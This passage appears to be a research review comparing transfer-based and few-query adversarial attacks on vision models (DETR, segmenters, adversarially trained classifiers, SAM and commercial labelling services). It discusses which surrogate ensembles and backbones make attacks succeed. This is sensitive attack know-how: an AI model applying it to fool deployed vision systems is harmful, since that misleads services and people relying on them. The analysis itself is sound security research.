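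DETR was the hardest victim model to attack at every pixel budget. The table gives targeted success rates, in percent, for attacks that used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, with balanced weights and up to five queries.

| Images | Pixel budget | DETR | Average of the other four victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 10 | 29.0 | 53.6 |
| VOC | 20 | 48.0 | 72.2 |
| VOC | 30 | 58.8 | 80.4 |
| COCO | 10 | 15.4 | 34.4 |
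| COCO | 20 | 31.0 | 54.4 |
| COCO | 30 | 36.6 | 62.9 |

Interpolating between these budgets, I estimate that on both datasets the attacker would need a budget of about 25 against DETR to match its success rate against the other victims at a budget of 10.

The weight search worked at least as well on DETR as on the others. At a budget of 10 on VOC, it multiplied the odds of success (successes per failure) by 2.9 for DETR and by 2.4 to 2.6 for the other four. The attack was already weaker on DETR with the first image, which fooled it only 12.2% of the time.

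Adding convolutional surrogates narrowed the gap between DETR and the average of the other victims from 24.6 points with two surrogates to 18.1 points with five, although none of the five was a transformer.

The backbone is unlikely to explain the gap, since DETR has a ResNet-50. Nazeri and colleagues also found little difference between DETRs with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones, but much weaker transfer from DETR to a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50. Their own attack, which also used the losses of DETR's intermediate decoder layers, kept 87% to 99.5% of its effect on other DETR variants but only 43.5% on Faster R-CNN, where PGD kept 54.8%. An attack that relies more on the transformer apparently transfers less well to a detector without one.

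PGD was a stronger black-box attack on Faster R-CNN than the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step where PGD takes many small ones. Nazeri and colleagues also report a higher transfer ratio for the one-step attack, 66.9%, but this ratio divides the damage to the victim by the damage to the surrogate, and the one-step attack damaged the surrogate much less. It lowered the AP of DETR, the surrogate, by 0.127, so Faster R-CNN lost about 0.085. PGD lowered DETR's AP by 0.325, so Faster R-CNN lost about 0.178.

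Those tests transfer attacks from DETR to Faster R-CNN, the opposite direction to EBAD. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) notes that, in EBAD's direction, three earlier attacks crafted on Faster R-CNN transfer to YOLO and SSD but perform poorly against detection transformers.

### Adding a transformer to the ensemble

In the EBAD supplement, Cai and colleagues replaced YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR and repeated the attack at a budget of 20 on VOC. The table gives targeted success rates in percent, with balanced weights.

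| Second surrogate, with Faster R-CNN | Weight search | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | No | 41.0 | 50.4 | 44.8 | 57.0 | 21.6 |
| Deformable DETR | No | 47.2 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 26.5 |
| YOLOv3 | Yes | 66.9 | 74.4 | 68.0 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| Deformable DETR | Yes | 74.9 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 84.0 | 56.0 |

With the search, the swap raised the success rate on DETR from 48.0% to 56.0%. This is weak evidence that including a transformer in the ensemble helps the attack succeed on other transformers, for three reasons.

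RetinaNet, which has no transformer, also gained 8.0 points. The swap changed the backbone as well as the head, because YOLOv3 uses Darknet-53 and the standard Deformable DETR uses a ResNet-50. Both gains could come from a better match between backbones.

The second concern is the sample size. All sixteen results for the other four victims in the Deformable DETR experiment are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 images. Some, such as 26.5%, can't come from exactly 500 images. With 200 images, the 8-point gain on DETR is only about two standard errors.

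Third, Deformable DETR is a modified DETR, so success with it in the ensemble would show that a close relative of the victim helps, but not that one transformer helps against transformers in general, such as detectors with a Swin backbone.

The stop-sign experiment in the BASES paper includes a similar test in which the attacker hides an object. Cai and colleagues added surrogates one at a time and attacked RetinaNet, Deformable DETR and RepPoints, a convolutional detector that represents each object as a set of points. Each table cell gives the success rate on 100 images and the average number of queries.

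| Surrogates | RetinaNet | RepPoints | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | 81%, 8.5 | 86%, 8.0 | 74%, 8.5 |
| With FreeAnchor | 100%, 3.9 | 99%, 2.8 | 95%, 5.4 |
| With FreeAnchor and DETR | 100%, 2.2 | 98%, 2.2 | 97%, 2.1 |
| With FreeAnchor, DETR and CenterNet | 100%, 2.0 | 99%, 2.1 | 99%, 2.1 |

Adding FreeAnchor, a convolutional detector, to the ensemble raised the success rate on Deformable DETR by 21 points. Adding DETR raised it by only 2 more but cut the average number of queries from 5.4 to 2.1, a larger reduction than on the other two victims. So a surrogate related to the victim saved queries, but the attack already worked without one. The goal in this test was to hide a stop sign at a budget of 16, which is much easier than relabelling, so the result doesn't show that convolutional surrogates are enough for relabelling.

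### Changing only the backbone of a segmenter

The segmentation experiments in the EBAD supplement are the clearest test of the backbone's role. Cai and colleagues kept the same six surrogate designs but changed their backbones from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101. The table reports the mIoU of the victim, a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone, after untargeted attacks on VOC images. The victim's mIoU on clean images is 78.5.

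| Surrogates | Queries | ResNet-50 surrogates | ResNet-101 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 38.5 | 24.8 |
| Six | 0 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| Two | 20 | 27.5 | 8.8 |
| Six | 20 | 18.1 | 4.0 |

Results for DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101 are almost the same. With six surrogates and 20 queries, its mIoU fell to 17.6 with ResNet-50 surrogates and to 3.3 with ResNet-101 surrogates.

Matching the target's backbone helped more than adding surrogates. A single FCN with the matching backbone did as well without queries as six surrogates with the other backbone. Two surrogates with the matching backbone and 20 queries did far better than six that didn't match.

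The search was also more effective with matching surrogates. With six of them, 20 queries cut the remaining mIoU by two thirds, but only by a quarter with ResNet-50 surrogates. So the queries don't make up for a poor choice of surrogates.

ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 differ mainly in depth, so the loss from a mismatch is surprisingly large. Two segmenters with the same backbone usually also start from the same pretrained weights, so the test can't separate the effect of the design from that of the weights. An attacker who trained a ResNet-101 from scratch might benefit less from matching the backbone.

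The supplement also includes victims with less closely related backbones, including MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, and ResNeSt, which adds an attention mechanism to ResNet. Cai and colleagues used surrogates with ResNet-50 backbones and the targeted attack from their main experiments, in which the attacker relabels the largest region. The table gives the pixel success ratio in percent.

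| Victim | One surrogate, no queries | Five surrogates, no queries | Five surrogates, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, MobileNetV2 | 33.3 | 38.9 | 53.1 |
| FCN, ResNeSt | 1.0 | 3.1 | 34.6 |
| PSPNet, MobileNetV2 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 30.2 |
| PSPNet, ResNeSt | 2.7 | 8.3 | 60.4 |

For victims with unfamiliar backbones, the 20 queries raised the average success ratio from 15% to 45%. For the ResNet victims in the main experiments, the ratio rose from 36% to 80% with the same attack. Unfamiliar backbones cut the final ratio by almost half, though the queries still tripled the starting ratio.

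The first attempt did not predict the final result well. The two PSPNets started at about 8%, but one ended at 60% and the other at 30%. Similarity of design was no better a predictor. With a single surrogate, an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone, the attack relabelled 33% of the region on the FCN with MobileNetV2 but only 1% on the FCN with ResNeSt, although ResNeSt is much closer to ResNet-50.

As in the other EBAD experiments, some of the gain from queries may come from extra gradient steps and repeated tries.

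### Victims with other training data

In each of the EBAD experiments, the surrogates and victims learned from the same dataset, which may matter a great deal. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of why attacks transfer. One is that models learn faint patterns in the training data that people can't see but that correlate with the labels. Two models trained on the same images would pick up many of the same patterns, and an attack that exploits those patterns would work on both.

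No EBAD experiment tests a victim trained on different data from the surrogates. The driving experiment by Nazeri and colleagues doesn't either, because they retrained both DETR and Faster R-CNN on KITTI. A victim with its own training set would probably also have its own class list, and a targeted attack needs a wrong label that exists in both the surrogates' list and the victim's.

### A vision transformer and twenty classifiers

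For some kinds of victim, the only few-query evidence comes from classifiers. In the BASES replay test, Cai and colleagues saved the images from a search against VGG-19 and tried them on six classifiers that return only a label. The attack fooled the five convolutional classifiers on almost all of the 100 images. The sixth was ViT-L-16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and relates them by attention. The first saved image fooled it 18% of the time, and trying the whole sequence raised this to 63%.

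Each of the six victim models had a related model among the 20 surrogates. For ViT-L-16, it was the smaller ViT-B-16, the only transformer in the ensemble, which started with 5% of the total weight.

A short search can't change ViT-B-16's 5% share of the ensemble weight much. Cai and colleagues changed one weight at a time by 0.005, a tenth of the average weight. Even if every change to ViT-B-16's weight were an increase and the other weights stayed equal to one another, doubling its share to 10% would take 11 changes. In a fixed cycle through 20 surrogates, those changes need more than 400 queries, while BASES ran for at most 50. An attacker who expects a transformer would probably do better to include several transformers in the ensemble from the start, although Cai and colleagues did not test this.

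Because the replay doesn't adapt to the victim, the 63% comes from trying several images. That is still much higher than the rate for plain transfer in the 2026 classifier benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where a targeted attack with four convolutional surrogates fooled transformers less than 1% of the time. The two tests used different models and ensembles of different sizes, so the difference doesn't measure what the extra tries add.

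### Adversarially trained victims

Adversarial training is the most effective defence tested against BASES. Djilani and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers using ten surrogates with ordinary training and a pixel budget of 4, compared with 16 in the original BASES experiments. BASES fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 81% of images.

The table gives success rates, in percent, on adversarially trained classifiers. Square Attack uses queries but no surrogates. AutoAttack, a standard test of defences, has full access to the victim, so its success rate is a rough upper bound.

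| Adversarially trained victim | BASES | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 16.1 | 43.8 |
| Swin-B | 1.0 | 8.7 | 27.1 |
| Swin-L | 1.3 | 8.7 | 26.0 |

On these victims, the search over pixels beat the search over weights by a factor of at least about six. The search over weights can only submit images that its surrogates produce, and perturbations that fool ordinary models have little effect on adversarially trained ones.

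When Djilani and colleagues doubled the query limit against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, BASES's success rate rose only from 13.8% to 14.1%. Both rates are higher than the 2.8% in the table, probably because their test allowed a larger perturbation.

Switching to an adversarially trained Wide ResNet-101-2 and Swin-B as surrogates raised the success rate of BASES on Swin-L from 1.3% to 12.6%, about half of what AutoAttack achieved with full access. However, this was a favourable case, because the Swin-B surrogate and the Swin-L victim were two sizes of the same architecture, trained with the same group's recipe.

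The same change cut the attack's success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%. An attacker would therefore have to know how the victim was trained, or include both kinds of surrogate and use the victim's answers to choose between them. Weight search is well suited to making that choice, but Djilani and colleagues report only the two separate cases.

Djilani and colleagues also attacked a defence that combines an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. It was the second most robust of their nine models against AutoAttack, but BASES fooled it more often than it fooled some models with much simpler defences. They suggest that the ordinary model makes the defence vulnerable to perturbations made on ordinary surrogates.

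The closest test on a defended detector uses patches and no queries. The defence in *AdROD* flags an object as a possible attack target if the detectors it generates differ widely in their confidence. To avoid this check, the attacker trained a patch that also made the surrogates' confidences agree. This patch worked no better than one trained only to hide the object, apparently because the two aims conflict.

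### Commercial services

Cai and colleagues tested BASES on the labelling service of Google Cloud Vision. They did not know its architecture, training data or full list of labels. They chose 100 images that the service labelled correctly and used 20 ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, with a budget of 12. The attack changed the top label on 91% of images, using 2.9 queries on average. TREMBA, an earlier attack that searches the inputs of a trained perturbation generator, needed about 8 queries in a similar experiment.

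The success criterion was lenient. The service usually returns ten labels from a very broad vocabulary, and any change to the first one counted as a success. Changing the top label from "dog" to "mammal" would count, even though both labels are correct.

Targeted attacks on the same service are much harder. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) crafted images on a single adversarially trained ResNet-50, without using the service's responses, and then sent them to the service. An attack succeeded if the target label appeared anywhere in the returned list. Across 100 images, the service was much harder to fool than the research models in the same paper.

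*DP-TRAE* (2025) describes an untargeted attack on Baidu's object recognition service, which returns categories for an image. The attack starts from a perturbation made with full access to another model, then refines it with a limited number of queries. It succeeded on 92% of 50 images, in many cases before using all its queries, which again suggests that the starting perturbation accounted for much of the success.

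These services label whole images and do not place boxes around objects. Cai and colleagues show a few images, made by attacking classifiers, that also fooled Google's object detection service, but they give no success rate. Panebianco and colleagues cite detection services from Clarifai and api4ai, which researchers could use for a proper test.

### Victims that few-query ensembles have not faced

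Researchers have not published few-query ensemble results for detectors with transformer backbones, detectors trained on different data from the surrogates, adversarially trained detectors, current versions of YOLO, Segment Anything, or open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever objects the user names in text. For commercial detection services, the only published results are the example images in the BASES paper. The models in the EBAD detector experiments all date from 2020 or earlier.

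Some transfer attacks also work on newer or less familiar detectors. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), images crafted on YOLOv8x alone succeeded 80.4% of the time against Faster R-CNN, 84.4% against RetinaNet and 73.6% against a Swin Transformer detector. DAG, an older attack, had a success rate of 16.2%. These figures are promising for an attacker, but they can't be compared with the EBAD rates, which measure how often an attack relabels one object as a chosen class within a fixed pixel budget.

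Results for patches are mixed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports good transfer in both directions between Faster R-CNN and YOLO versions up to YOLOv9. In *AdvSerial*, a patch trained on YOLOv2 cut recall, the share of people the detector found, to 64% on YOLOv8n and 67% on YOLOv10n. On YOLOv12n, whose backbone uses attention, recall stayed at 92%, and none of the seven rival patches did clearly better. The thermal-clothing attack by Zhu and colleagues worked on YOLOv11 and several recent DETR variants, but its ensemble included a model related to each.

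Segment Anything (SAM) is a family of segmenters that outline any object the user points to. SAM2 extends this to video, and SAM3 also accepts a concept written in text, so it is the closest equivalent to an open-vocabulary detector. Early attacks on SAM needed to know where the user would click. Later attacks avoid this by targeting the image encoder, which turns the picture into features, but *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) notes that researchers have barely checked whether these attacks transfer to other models built on SAM.

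Recent tests mostly transfer attacks between models of the same family. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026) reports that perturbations remain effective when moved unchanged between SAM2.1 and four video trackers derived from it. But all five systems use the large SAM2.1 model, so a perturbation that fools its encoder is likely to affect them all. In a separate test, perturbations also transferred effectively across the four sizes of SAM2.1, which is closer to the ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 comparison for segmenters.

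*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) trains one perturbation on SAM3 using only still images, then applies it to SAM3.1, the next version, and to video. Attacking only the first frame of a 15-frame clip lowered mask AP on the later, clean frames by 4.0 points. Attacking the first 14 frames lowered it by 10.4 points on the last, clean frame. Damage to the model's memory of earlier frames therefore lasts into frames the attacker never touched, an effect that an attacker working on single images would not see.
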